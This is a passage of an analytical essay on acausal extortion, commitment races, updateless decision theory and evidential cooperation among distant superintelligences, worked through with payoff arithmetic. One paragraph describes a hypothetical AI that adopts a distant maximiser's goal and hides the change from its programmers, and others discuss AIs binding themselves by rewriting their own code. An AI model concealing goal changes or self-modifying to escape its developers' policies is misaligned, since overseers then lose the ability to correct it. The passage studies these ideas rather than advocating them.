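Let q be the probability that the target concedes, g what the threatener gains if it does, and c what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat if it doesn't. Threatening pays if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

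q × g > (1 − q) × c, or equivalently q > c / (g + c)

If g is 10 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, so the distant AI breaks even if it is refused ten times out of eleven. If a target cares so little about distant regions that the AI must do a hundred times as much harm, and c rises in proportion, the threshold rises to 100/110, or about 91 per cent.

In an example from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob gives her $1,000. She could gain twice what she could lose, so the threat is profitable on average if the chance that Bob gives in is above one-third. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a button for Bob, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in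 retaliation, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and the threshold rises to 71 per cent. The Earth AI might also have a counterthreat, because the distant AI cares what happens on Earth and the Earth AI could do something there that the distant AI would hate.

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* also proposes that extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target more than the threatener. *Credible commitments*, a text on deterrence, rejects the similar claim that a threat must hurt the target more to be credible. The inequality supports this rejection, since it doesn't include h. But the heuristic has some merit when the demand is for money, because the threatener gains only what the target hands over, and a sensible target won't hand over more than it stands to lose. If the threat hurts the threatener more than the target, c must then be larger than g, and the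 threat is worth making only if the target is more likely than not to concede. Between separate regions nobody hands anything over, so the target's potential loss doesn't limit the threatener's gain in this way. The Earth AI might need very few resources to build statues that the distant AI values highly, so a small demand could bring a large gain.

Other features of the distant case make threats less profitable. The threatener has to pay for its model of the target, whatever the target then does. Suppose it spends m to learn enough to frame a threat, though not enough to foresee the answer. The threshold becomes (c + m) / (g + c). The target may also fail to work out that the threat exists or what it demands. If it succeeds with probability r, and would then concede with probability s, the overall chance of concession is r × s. The threat pays only if

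s > (c + m) / (r × (g + c))

With g at 10 and c at 1, the target's willingness to concede has to exceed the following values.

| Cost of the model (m) | Chance that the target works out the threat (r) | Willingness to concede needed (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9% |
| 1 | 100% | 18% |
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | No value is high enough |

Even if modelling the target took no resources, a threat wouldn't be worthwhile if the target had less than a 1 in 11 chance of working it out. Errors in the threatener's model make a threat even less worthwhile, because they give the target less reason to concede and so reduce s. Nobody knows what m or r would be for two AIs in separate parts of the universe. An AI with a galaxy's worth of computers might need only a small share of them for modelling. But it would never have observed the mind it had to model, and extra computing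 power can't supply the missing observations.

### Opposing demands

A universe large enough to contain an AI that wants statues on Earth probably also contains AIs that want none there. If both kinds make threats, the Earth AI will displease one of them whatever it does. The forum discussion *is acausal extortion possible* considers the extreme case in which every possible world is real. Every possible demand is then made by somebody, and the Earth AI would have to work out the combined effect of all these demands. The objection resembles a familiar reply to Pascal's Wager, that worshipping one god may anger another.

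In the discussion *many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, a commenter replies that civilizations build AIs rather than picking them at random from the space of possible minds, so the AIs' goals may be far from evenly spread. If 51 per cent of the threatened harm would punish not building statues and 49 per cent would punish building them, the difference, 2 per cent of an enormous total, could still outweigh the resources the statues would require.

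This reply shows that the demands need not cancel, but the Earth AI also has to know which demand outweighs the other. If it knows only that they probably don't balance exactly, it has no more reason to build statues than to ban them. The problem is worst for very improbable threats. An AI that would respond to a threat with a probability of 10^−12 needs to know that the opposite threat isn't equally likely, and it is hard to see what evidence about unobservable agents could establish such a small difference.

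Most rival demands would not be exact opposites. One threatener might want Earth covered in statues and another in pyramids. If n threateners each demand the whole planet and the Earth AI satisfies one of them at random, each has a 1/n chance of getting what it wants. With g at 10 and c at 1, their threats are profitable only if there are fewer than eleven threateners.

Competition therefore limits how many threats are profitable, but some may remain. The threateners can't tell one another who else is making a demand, so too many might commit themselves and then carry out most of their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls a contest in which extorters outbid one another with ever larger threats a "threat auction", and tentatively judges that such auctions wouldn't work very well. Meeting one of many demands does little to protect the target, so it has more reason to refuse them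 all. The threateners might do better with a joint demand, such as statues on half the planet and pyramids on the other half, but they would have to agree on it without any contact.

This objection depends mainly on the mix of threateners in the universe. Even an AI willing to give in to any credible threat would struggle to work out which one to obey. It would have to consider all the demands together, because giving in to the first threat it thought of would not protect it from the others.

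### Carrying out a threat after a refusal

Once the Earth AI has refused, creating suffering leaves the distant AI worse off by c and gains it nothing. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener that cannot bind itself, and finds that it can't extract any money with a threat that would leave it worse off if carried out. Human extorters often carry out such threats anyway to convince future victims that they are serious. But the Earth AI will never learn what the distant AI did, and if the distant AI has no rivals in its own region either, there may be nobody else to convince.

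The best reply to this objection is that the threatener may be updateless. If enough targets concede, a policy of punishing refusal has positive expected value beforehand, and an updateless threatener follows it even when doing so leaves it worse off. A threatener that follows CDT has no reason to punish a refusal, and wouldn't bind itself in advance to do so. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on the threatener's decision theory.

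Updatelessness can also count against making threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that an agent that sets aside what it knows about its own position might consider itself as likely to be a victim as an extorter. If its choice is strongly correlated with other agents' choices, it may then prefer a policy of never extorting anyone, even if it turns out that it could profit from extortion.

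A threatener that could predict its targets perfectly would never need to carry out a threat, because it would threaten only those that would give in, as a footnote in *Research priorities for preventing threats* explains. But a reader commenting on the essay points out that a threatener can choose not to predict its targets' responses. It can commit to threatening everyone, and the commitment is credible because the threatener never checks what kind of agent it is dealing with.

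The resources needed for modelling give threateners another reason not to model their targets. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an investor can pay $7,000 to simulate an AI assistant before trusting it with her $100,000. In one equilibrium, she runs the simulation only five times in six, and the company behind the assistant has it steal the money 7 per cent of the time. A threatener that had to spend resources on predictions might likewise skip some of them.

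For a threatener that doesn't look, q is the share of all its targets that concede. With the threshold at 9 per cent, the threatener gains overall if one AI in ten gives in, and it carries out its threats against the nine that refuse. Whether this happens to the Earth AI depends on how AIs elsewhere respond to threats. The Earth AI's own policy matters only if their policies are correlated with it or the threatener looks.

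The ability to threaten might matter even if nobody states a threat. Treutlein discusses John Nash's theory of bargaining in which each side's fallback is the most advantageous threat it could make. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players get 3 each if they don't cooperate. The second player can give up 1 of its 3 to reduce the first player's payoff by 6. If they bargain with that threat as the fallback, the compromise gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75, so the first ends up worse off than if they had never bargained. Treutlein doubts that this is the right model. It assumes players can commit to acts that hurt themselves, and he finds it reasonable that rational agents should refuse to treat a threat as the fallback. He thinks threats should matter even less between distant agents that cooperate only through correlation, though he leaves the question open.

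### Not thinking about threateners

If the Earth AI never thinks about distant agents, r is zero and a threat against it can't succeed. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends designing the first advanced AI not to think about aliens at all. One danger it describes is that the AI might model a distant paperclip maximiser and conclude that something terrible will happen unless it adopts the same goal and hides the change from its programmers. An AI that can't model such a mind, or that doesn't consider decision theories like FDT, is safe from this. People often dismiss Roko's basilisk, a hypothetical future AI that threatens those who failed to help create it, partly because humans can't model such an AI in any detail.

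This objection depends more than the other two on the target's own policy, which a capable AI may find hard to keep. Arbital acknowledges that the designers would have to exclude a question that an advanced AI would naturally consider, for instance when it wondered why humans have seen no sign of aliens. An AI built for limited tasks can do without the answer, but a dominant AI that plans to settle other star systems probably needs to know whether it will meet anyone there. An AI that avoids the subject because it fears threats has also already thought of them, and a rough idea of what threateners want may be enough for a threat to work.

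Even complete ignorance of a threat protects the AI only from threateners that know it is ignorant. One that threatens everyone without checking what they know will carry out its threat against an AI that has never thought of it, just as it would against an AI that refused.

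## Refusing threats and the race to commit first

The simplest defence against extortion is to be an agent that never gives in. The distant AI that wants statues on Earth has no reason to threaten a target it knows will refuse.

Refusing is hard once a threat has been made. Schwarz opens his critique of functional decision theory with a case of blackmail. The victim would be better off if he were the kind of person who refuses, because the blackmailer would then leave him alone. But once the demand arrives, he is better off paying than being exposed. Schwarz accepts that irrational people sometimes do better in such cases, but denies that this makes their choices rational.

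### Refusal as a policy

Yudkowsky, who proposed FDT with Soares, draws the opposite conclusion. He favours *logical decision theories*, the family that includes FDT. If an agent of this kind settles on refusing, a threatener with an accurate model of it will predict refusal and have no reason to go ahead. The agent still refuses if a threat does arrive, just as an FDT agent leaves the visible $1,000 in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. This policy matters for an AI that follows EDT or FDT, or that hedges between theories. An AI that follows CDT doesn't need it against purely acausal threats, which it ignores anyway.

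Flat refusal is a clumsy response to a demand that is only somewhat greedy. DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) discusses a more flexible version, which he calls the Fair Policy. The agent commits to a fair demand and rejects unfair ones with a probability that rises with their unfairness. Suppose two agents can share $10 if they agree on a split, and one insists on $9. If the other accepts the remaining $1 only 55 per cent of the time, the greedy agent expects $4.95, slightly less than the $5 it would get from an even split, and the two still reach a deal more often than not. The policy also removes the incentive to make the $9 demand irrevocable, for example by sending a rock with "$9" painted on it to negotiate.

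Both versions deter only a threatener whose behaviour depends on the target's policy.

### Threateners that do not respond

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin work through a case where that dependence may be missing. They use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice loses 10 if both drivers dare (drive straight on) and crash, 1 if she swerves while the other dares, and nothing if she dares while the other swerves. Her opponent moves first but predicts her perfectly. A normal predictor swerves if it foresees that Alice will dare regardless, so she loses nothing against this type by doing so. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever she does. If Alice gives the crazy type a probability of p, she loses 10p on average by daring regardless, and 1 by following a policy of swerving when the predictor dares.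 She should therefore dare regardless only if p is below one-tenth.

The same calculation applies to threats. Let d be the loss from conceding, h the harm from an executed threat, and p the probability that the threatener is unresponsive. If conceding reliably averts the harm, refusal is the better policy only while p is below d/h. When the harm is a thousand times the loss from conceding, refusal stops being the better policy once p reaches one in a thousand. An AI that cares about suffering everywhere could easily face a ratio like that, since building statues takes few resources and a galaxy has room for a great deal of suffering. But the calculation treats p as fixed. If agents give in to unresponsive threateners, others have a reason to build more of them, which raises p.

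A threatener could be unresponsive because it is simple. In *Blackmail, continued*, a forum discussion, one commenter compares an American prosecutor to a short computer script that threatens many charges, settles for a reasonable conviction if the defendant pleads guilty, and otherwise seeks the harshest punishment it can. No signal from the defendant changes the script. An alien AI might have a similar routine left over from its training or its makers' evolution.

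A sophisticated threatener could also have a reason to punish refusers it recognises. Another comment in the discussion points out that sparing them might lead everyone else to expect the same treatment. Refusers' safety therefore depends partly on how many others would concede. This also applies to distant agents, who would never see a refuser go free but could predict that the threatener spares refusers, which would give them a reason to refuse too.

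Mistakes matter less between distant agents than between neighbours. A distant threatener that wrongly believes the Earth AI has conceded has no reason to do harm. The danger is that a threatener commits to carrying out its threat because a rough model predicts that the target will give in, then builds a better model that predicts a refusal.

### Committing first

If a target can protect itself by committing to refuse, a threatener can try to commit before the target does. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes the race that may follow among agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past malice produced their options. Such agents threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. When two of them meet, the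 one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Each therefore wants to commit early, before it has thought carefully, even though both would gain if both thought for longer.

The race is to be *logically first*, which can differ from being first in time. One agent is logically first if it settles its policy without working out the other's, and the other works out that policy before settling its own. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the other along its own subjective timeline, and gives way to the commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. No message has to pass between them. Suppose an alien AI fixed its policy a billion years ago, after modelling the kinds of AI that planets like Earth produce and adjusting to what it expected of them. An Earth AI that settled its policy without working out the alien's would be logically first, despite coming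 into existence a billion years later.

If neither agent takes account of the other, both may commit. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's, leaving demands that total 120 per cent of the resource.

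A reasonable agent could still take this gamble. Suppose two AIs get 50 each if both wait, but end up in a conflict that leaves them with nothing if both lock in a demand for 60. If only one locks in, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. An AI that thinks there is a probability p that the other has locked in expects 60(1 − p) from locking in and 40p + 50(1 − p) from waiting. Locking in is better whenever p is below one-fifth. If both AIs put the chance at 10 per cent, both lock in and get nothing. They would avoid this if each treated its own choice as strong evidence of the other's, but they would have to be very alike for that.

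The agents need not be greedy either. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Suppose the AIs are dividing 100 units, and the second has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the first and 33 to the second. If each AI adopts the standard that favours it, the first demands 67 and the second 50. Each regards the other as the bully, and they go to war.

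Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he doesn't claim that they usually end in disaster. He also answers the objection that humans rarely make threats that would be harmful to carry out. He says an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, and it might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would exploit a reputation for weakness.

### Whether updatelessness ends the race

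Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that most of the difficulty remains even for an updateless agent. Such an agent acts as its earlier self would have wanted, so it seems to have no need to commit before it learns about a rival's commitment. But it must still choose whether to let its action depend on what the other agent does. Doing so means it can always avoid a crash, but it also lets the other agent exploit it by being aggressive, while ignoring what the other does prevents this exploitation at the risk of a crash. Which option the agent chooses depends on its prior, the beliefs it held before it learned anything about the other agent.

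Yudkowsky objected in a comment that this misdescribes updatelessness. He wrote that a rational agent should never be afraid to learn something, because learning only means reacting as one's past self would have wished. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn freely. But he worried about whether its actions should depend on what it learns, a question that agents with different priors may answer in incompatible ways. He knew of no convincing argument that most superintelligences would end up with compatible priors.

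Yudkowsky's position has some intuitive support, since very intelligent agents ought to be able to avoid a mistake that humans can foresee. Soto replies that some tasks get harder as the agent gets smarter. A Go program that improves enough will beat humans easily, but it will never easily beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may get better at coordinating, but also at getting slightly more than their share. It's an open question which ability grows faster, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

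DiGiovanni reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He grants that updatelessness could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an agent that had never thought of a fairer deal. But if two updateless agents both ignore the other's demand, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each has reason to dare if its prior is that the other will probably swerve. A crash is bad for both, but each may still have judged the risk worthwhile beforehand.

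He also argues that the Fair Policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the other side adjusts its policy to the agent's own. DiGiovanni finds the second assumption hard to justify, because an agent that follows the Fair Policy is itself refusing to adjust. The first requires more than a shared decision theory, because two followers of FDT could still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the claim that they certainly will.

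One of Yudkowsky's proposals would reduce the losses from disagreements about fairness. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for each, but would also accept 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, and so on. Two agents with somewhat different ideas of fairness should then find an outcome they both accept. Neither gains by starting from a more selfish position, because each step gives the other side less than the fair outcome would.

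In DiGiovanni's counterexample, an AI called Clippy declines to take part in the procedure because it is confident that its opponent, Friendly, will back down, and it fears that Friendly will demand more once the procedure has made conflict less harmful. Friendly could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. That is difficult even for AIs in contact with each other, and agents in separate parts of the universe would have to infer it from their models.

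Macé and colleagues propose letting an agent revise its commitments when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. An *open-mindedly updateless* agent then asks what prior it should have had at the start, and follows the policy that this prior would have favoured. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also defends this approach. Suppose Alice plans to dare whatever the predictor does, and has never considered that the predictor might be crazy. When the predictor dares, she is surprised, and this possibility occurs to her. If she decides that she should have given it a probability above one-tenth, she swerves.

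A normal predictor could foresee this and dare on purpose, to make her think of the idea. Macé and colleagues show that no rule can always be both optimal by the agent's revised beliefs and immune to this kind of manipulation. They prefer the optimal rule and accept that others will sometimes exploit it. That choice seems reasonable for an AI whose early picture of the universe is bound to be incomplete, but it gives up part of the protection that refusing threats was supposed to provide.

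### Conditional commitments

Agents that can read each other's code can also make their commitments conditional. The simplest such program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither could do better by submitting something else. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

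That program is brittle, because one stray character in the other player's code makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's *robust* version uses simulation instead. It cooperates with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and otherwise simulates the other program's move against it and copies that move. If both players use this program, each simulation contains another, but every level has a 1 per cent chance of ending the chain by cooperating. The chain ends after 100 levels on average, and each level above then copies the cooperative move. Other versions cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will.

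DiGiovanni notes that even a CDT agent can submit such a program, because programs that read each other interact causally. But the agents need access to each other's code, and a distant AI can only guess what that code is. Agents in contact would still have to verify that the code they were shown governs the other's behaviour.

Conditional programs also leave open which bargain the players reach. DiGiovanni points out that one player's program might use a biased coin to insist on a deal that is barely better for the other than mutual defection. Under Hofstadter's payoffs, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. A program could defect 65 per cent of the time, cooperate otherwise, and threaten permanent defection unless the other player always cooperates. If the other player accepts, the program earns $4.30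 on average and leaves the other with $1.05. Accepting is still better than mutual defection, so the outcome again depends on who commits first.

### Norms among strangers

*Acausal normalcy* is the more hopeful idea that civilizations have little to gain from elaborate one-to-one dealings with simulated strangers. They do better to ask what nearly all reflective civilizations would find acceptable, much as human moral philosophers already do. Respect for boundaries is a likely shared norm, since almost any agent has something like a skin, a home or a border that it wants others to cross only with its consent. Such a norm would naturally rule out extortion.

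The idea relies on proofs, which are much cheaper than simulations of simulations. Let x mean "everyone follows the norm", and let □x mean that x is provable. Suppose the civilizations are disposed to follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would be enough to bring x about. In symbols, □(□x → x) → x. A short argument known as Payor's lemma then shows that they do follow it:

1. x → (□x → x), because anything true follows from any assumption.
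2. □x → □(□x → x), because whatever follows from something provable is provable too.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by the civilizations' disposition.
4. □x → x, from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because step 4 has just been proved.
6. x, from steps 3 and 5.

The argument shows that agents can rely on each other's reasoning without an endless regress, but it works equally well for any x, including "everyone pays tribute to the strongest". Something else has to make the civilizations choose a norm against extortion and acquire the disposition. A very powerful agent may see little reason to accept limits on what it does to weaker ones. The proposal's author strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

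In 2021, the Center on Long-Term Risk described a small experiment that bears on whether separately developed AIs would converge. Its researchers trained AI players with an algorithm called LOLA, then paired players from different training runs to imitate AIs from different developers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these pairs did about as well as pairs trained together. They often did badly in a game called Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different ones. Both games have cooperative outcomes, but only the second has several that the players rank differently. The players were simple learners that couldn't reason about why their partners behaved as they did, so the result is little evidence about superintelligences, but it illustrates how agents can all learn to cooperate and still fail to agree on terms.

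Civilizations may find it easier to converge on a ban on extortion than on a rule for dividing resources, because "no threats" is a single obvious point, whereas a fair share can be defined in many ways. They would still have to agree on what counts as a threat, and strangers may use different baselines to judge that. If most civilizations converged on the ban, fewer targets would concede and fewer agents would be willing to threaten them. But even if convergence were nearly complete, the remaining threateners could still matter, because a very small probability of enormous harm can be enough to justify conceding.

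### What a dominant AI gains by waiting

An AI with no rival on Earth is under no local pressure to commit quickly. It can study decision theory for a thousand years before it adopts any policy towards distant agents, and agents that never observe it can't take advantage of the delay. It can also avoid contributing to a clash like the one over the two 60 per cent demands by not locking in demands of its own. Soto suggests that a new AI would find a few commitments clearly good, a few clearly bad, and most hard to judge. A dominant AI could adopt the clearly good ones and leave the rest until it knew more.

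Waiting doesn't settle who is logically first. As the AI thinks about other agents, it may work out what they have committed to, and Soto notes that even elementary game theory can reveal something about their commitments. An updateless AI loses nothing by finding out if Yudkowsky is right. But if Soto is right, the AI has to decide, while it still knows very little, how far to let such discoveries influence it, and a thousand years of later study may not correct a bad decision.

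The AI also gains the freedom to wait only once it is dominant. It may have bound itself earlier, while it still had rivals, or its developers may have built in a crude bargaining policy that it now doesn't want to change. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls that he resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and says he is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything. An AI that can rewrite its own code might be able to bind itself. And if an AI elsewhere has hastily committed to punishing every refusal, it will do so no matter how long the AI on Earth takes to decide.

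## Cooperation with similar agents in unreachable places

Distant agents might also benefit a dominant AI without demanding anything from it. *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL) is the idea that an agent should help other value systems in its own region because its choice to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help its values in their own regions. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) gives the fullest statement of the argument, under the older name "multiverse-wide superrationality", after Hofstadter's term "superrationality".

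In one of Oesterheld's examples, an agent cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a region where little suffering remains. It can either reduce that suffering slightly, which adds 1 to its own utility, or create a society of happy people who make art and do science, which adds 100 to the utility of agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, another agent cares mainly about art and interesting things. Its world already has most of those, but also has wars, lonely people and suffering wild animals, and the agent could relieve much of this with little effort. If the two agents think alike, the first agent's decision to help is evidence that the second will help too. Each then gets more of what it wants than if both had pursued only their own goals.

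The argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) has four premises. The universe must contain many agents that reason in similar ways. They must care about what happens outside their own regions. They must want different things, and be able to advance one another's goals while giving up little of their own. Finally, each agent's choice must be evidence about the others' choices, and the agent must follow a decision theory that counts such evidence. An AI that is unsure whether that decision theory is right might still act on ECL because of the evidentialist's wager.

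### How large the universe is

Astronomers can observe about 46 billion light-years in every direction, and nothing suggests that space ends there. On the largest scales matter looks much the same everywhere, and nobody has detected any curvature of space. It is therefore reasonable to think that the universe continues well beyond the visible part, with similar contents. It is harder to tell whether it is infinite. A perfectly flat space of the simplest shape would be infinite, but a space that curved very slightly, or closed on itself at a great enough distance, would look the same from Earth.

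Two more speculative theories imply that there are further agents. In some versions of cosmic inflation, the rapid expansion of the very early universe never stops everywhere and keeps producing new regions. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world continually divides into branches that no longer affect one another. Physicists disagree about both. The many-worlds interpretation might also give an AI that follows CDT a reason to take part in ECL. If the AI commits to cooperating before the branches divide, it causes its successors in all of them to cooperate, so Oesterheld thinks it could accept a weaker form of ECL.

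A large universe could still have almost no civilizations, and nobody knows how often they arise. If one arises in every trillion regions the size of the visible universe, a universe a thousand times larger than the visible one probably contains only the civilization on Earth. In an infinite universe with the same physics and similar contents throughout, there would be infinitely many civilizations, however rare they were. But the total value would then be infinite whatever an AI did, so it would need another way to compare its options, such as the average value per region.

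### When cooperation pays

Suppose an AI can produce 10 units of value for its own goals, or 7 units of something that it and agents with other goals value equally. There are N other agents with its goals and N with different goals, and all of them face the same choice. If the AI cooperates by choosing the 7 units, the probability of cooperating rises by r<sub>s</sub> for each agent that shares its goals and by r<sub>o</sub> for each of the others.

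An agent that shares the AI's goals and switches to cooperating produces 7 units for those goals instead of 10, a loss of 3. An agent with other goals that switches produces 7 units where it would have produced nothing the AI wanted. The AI also gives up 3 units itself. Cooperating therefore changes the total by

N × (7r<sub>o</sub> − 3r<sub>s</sub>) − 3

When N is very large, the last term hardly matters, and cooperation is the better choice if 7r<sub>o</sub> is greater than 3r<sub>s</sub>. If both correlations are 0.1 percentage points, cooperation is better once each group has more than 750 agents.

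As in the evidentialist's wager, weak correlations can be enough when there are many agents, even if most of them don't correlate with the AI at all. Oesterheld denies that relying on weak correlations amounts to a bet on a tiny chance of an enormous reward. If each ball in a box of a million has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being blue, the box almost certainly contains many blue balls. The comparison works only if the correlations are largely independent. If the AI has a small chance of correlating with everybody and otherwise correlates with nobody, it is making the kind of bet Oesterheld wants to avoid.

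Some agents might be less likely to cooperate if the AI cooperates. Oesterheld expects few such agents and points out that large groups can't contain much negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing. More generally, if cooperating counts as 1 and defecting as 0, the average covariance between pairs in a group of n agents can be as high as 1/4 but no lower than −1/(4(n − 1)). For a group of a million, the lower limit is practically zero. An unusual agent's choices could still be much more negatively correlated with the others' than the average.

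### Neither verification nor threats

In ordinary acausal trade, such as the exchange of solar farms for trees, an agent must model its partner well enough to predict whether it will do its share. ECL requires no particular partner. Oesterheld argues that an agent should help even those who cannot help it. Suppose A can benefit only B, B can benefit only C, and C can benefit only A. B cannot help A in return, but if all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will help A.

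This kind of cooperation also doesn't require anyone to verify anything afterwards. An AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy needs a good reason to think, before it chooses, that the copy reasons as it does. A report of what the copy did would come too late to affect that choice. Threats have no obvious role, because the AI doesn't make its help conditional on anyone's response. If it declines to help, nobody punishes it, but it should expect more agents like it to decline too.

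Detailed knowledge of the other party makes acausal trade easier, but it can ruin ECL. Oesterheld writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power" and illustrates this with a game for twenty players, each of whom either gives every other player $2 or takes $5. If all of them give, each receives $38, and if all of them take, each receives $5. A postal worker who can predict the players almost perfectly tells one of them that 18 of the other 19 will take the money. Once she believes him, her own choice gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she takes the money too. He tells the other players much the same thing, and nearly everyone ends up with little more than $5.

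A powerful AI that had worked out how most distant civilizations behave would be in the same position as that player. Oesterheld proposes updatelessness as a remedy, because it would let the AI keep cooperating after learning this. An AI that rejected updatelessness might have to decide about ECL before it knew much about the other participants.

The difference between ECL and acausal trade isn't always sharp. An AI's choice may correlate with another agent's until the AI starts thinking about the correlation, and then stop correlating because the other agent never thinks about such things. To rule this out, the AI has to consider how the other agent would reason about the correlation, which is already a simple kind of mutual modelling. Because the correlation can be lost in this way, the AI can probably cooperate only with agents that also take acausal reasoning seriously.

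### Agreeing on a compromise without talking

In the example with 10 and 7 units, everyone knows which option is cooperative. Oesterheld uses a game about cake to show what happens when they don't. Three players who reason alike can send each other cake but cannot communicate. Player 1 values a vanilla cake at 2 and a strawberry cake at 1. Player 2 values strawberry at 4 and vanilla at 1, and player 3 values each at 1. Player 1 starts with one cake of each kind, player 2 with three vanilla cakes, and player 3 with one strawberry cake. The table gives the value of each player's cake at the start and under three possible divisions.

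| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three vanilla to player 1, one strawberry to player 2, the rest to player 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Two vanilla to player 1, two strawberry to player 2, the rest to player 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 4.8 | 6.7 | 1.9 |

Everyone prefers any of these divisions to no exchange, but player 1 prefers the first division and player 2 prefers the second. A player who has only decided to cooperate still doesn't know what to put in the boxes.

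Oesterheld proposes that all the participants maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. This follows from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, provided that the compromise ranks one prospect above another only if at least one participant prefers it. Agents in separate regions can then usually work independently, because the value that each region contributes adds to the total. One exception arises if someone wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the universe, because the value of producing a proof then depends on whether anyone else has already produced one.

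The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Scaling every utility function to run from 0 to 1 and adding them up can leave some participants worse off than if they had never cooperated. Oesterheld gives the example of a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. Under equal weights, the millionaire devotes half her resources to the beggar's wishes and gets very little back, so she has no reason to take part. He suggests choosing the weights so that everyone expects the same gain, though he leaves open how to measure that gain.

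Treutlein agrees that an efficient compromise requires everyone to maximise the same weighted sum, but he would choose it using bargaining theory. In his model, each agent has a *type*, made up of its values and its circumstances, and knows its own type but not anyone else's. Let p(t′ | t) be the probability that an agent of type t gives to some other agent's being of type t′. With very many agents, a compromise benefits type t if

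Σ p(t′ | t) × (what type t gains when type t′ compromises) ≥ p(t | t) × (what type t loses when its own type compromises)

where the sum covers all types other than t. In the example with 10 and 7 units, suppose the AI correlates equally with everybody and thinks that a share p of other agents have its goals. The condition becomes 7(1 − p) ≥ 3p, so the AI gains as long as it thinks that no more than 70 per cent of them share its goals.

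An agent that thinks nearly everyone shares its goals has little to gain from ECL. Suppose two types of agent are in symmetric positions, each agent can divide its resources between the two types' goals, and the value produced for each goal is the square root of the resources spent on it. The best compromise is then as follows.

| Share of other agents that an agent expects to have the other type's goals | Resources it gives to those goals | Gain over not cooperating |
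|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gain shrinks roughly with the square of the share, because the agent both gives less and receives less. Treutlein finds that the gain shrinks more slowly if value grows with the logarithm of resources.

Treutlein uses *dependency equilibria*, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to describe what rational agents would do in this setting. In a Nash equilibrium, the players choose independently, and each player's action is best given what the others do. In a dependency equilibrium, the players share a joint belief about everyone's actions, and each player's action is best given what it indicates about the others' actions. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. But Treutlein also proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency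 equilibrium, so the concept allows many possible compromises.

He suggests the Nash bargaining solution as a focal point, an outcome each agent might choose because it stands out. In the cake game, it gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes, and player 3 the rest. Agents who have never communicated would need a fairly strong reason to choose this solution over the alternatives. They would also have to agree on what each would have done without ECL, because the solution measures gains from that starting point.

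Another weakness of the Nash solution is that some participants may do better by forming a smaller group. Treutlein shows that if value adds up across regions, some compromise always exists that no group would want to leave, assuming the agents left outside respond in the way that is worst for the group while still pursuing their own goals efficiently. If the outsiders go back to doing what is best for themselves, there may be no such compromise, because a deal between two agents can harm a third. A dominant AI would therefore have to work out which group it belonged to as well as which bargain to adopt.

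### What a dominant AI would do differently

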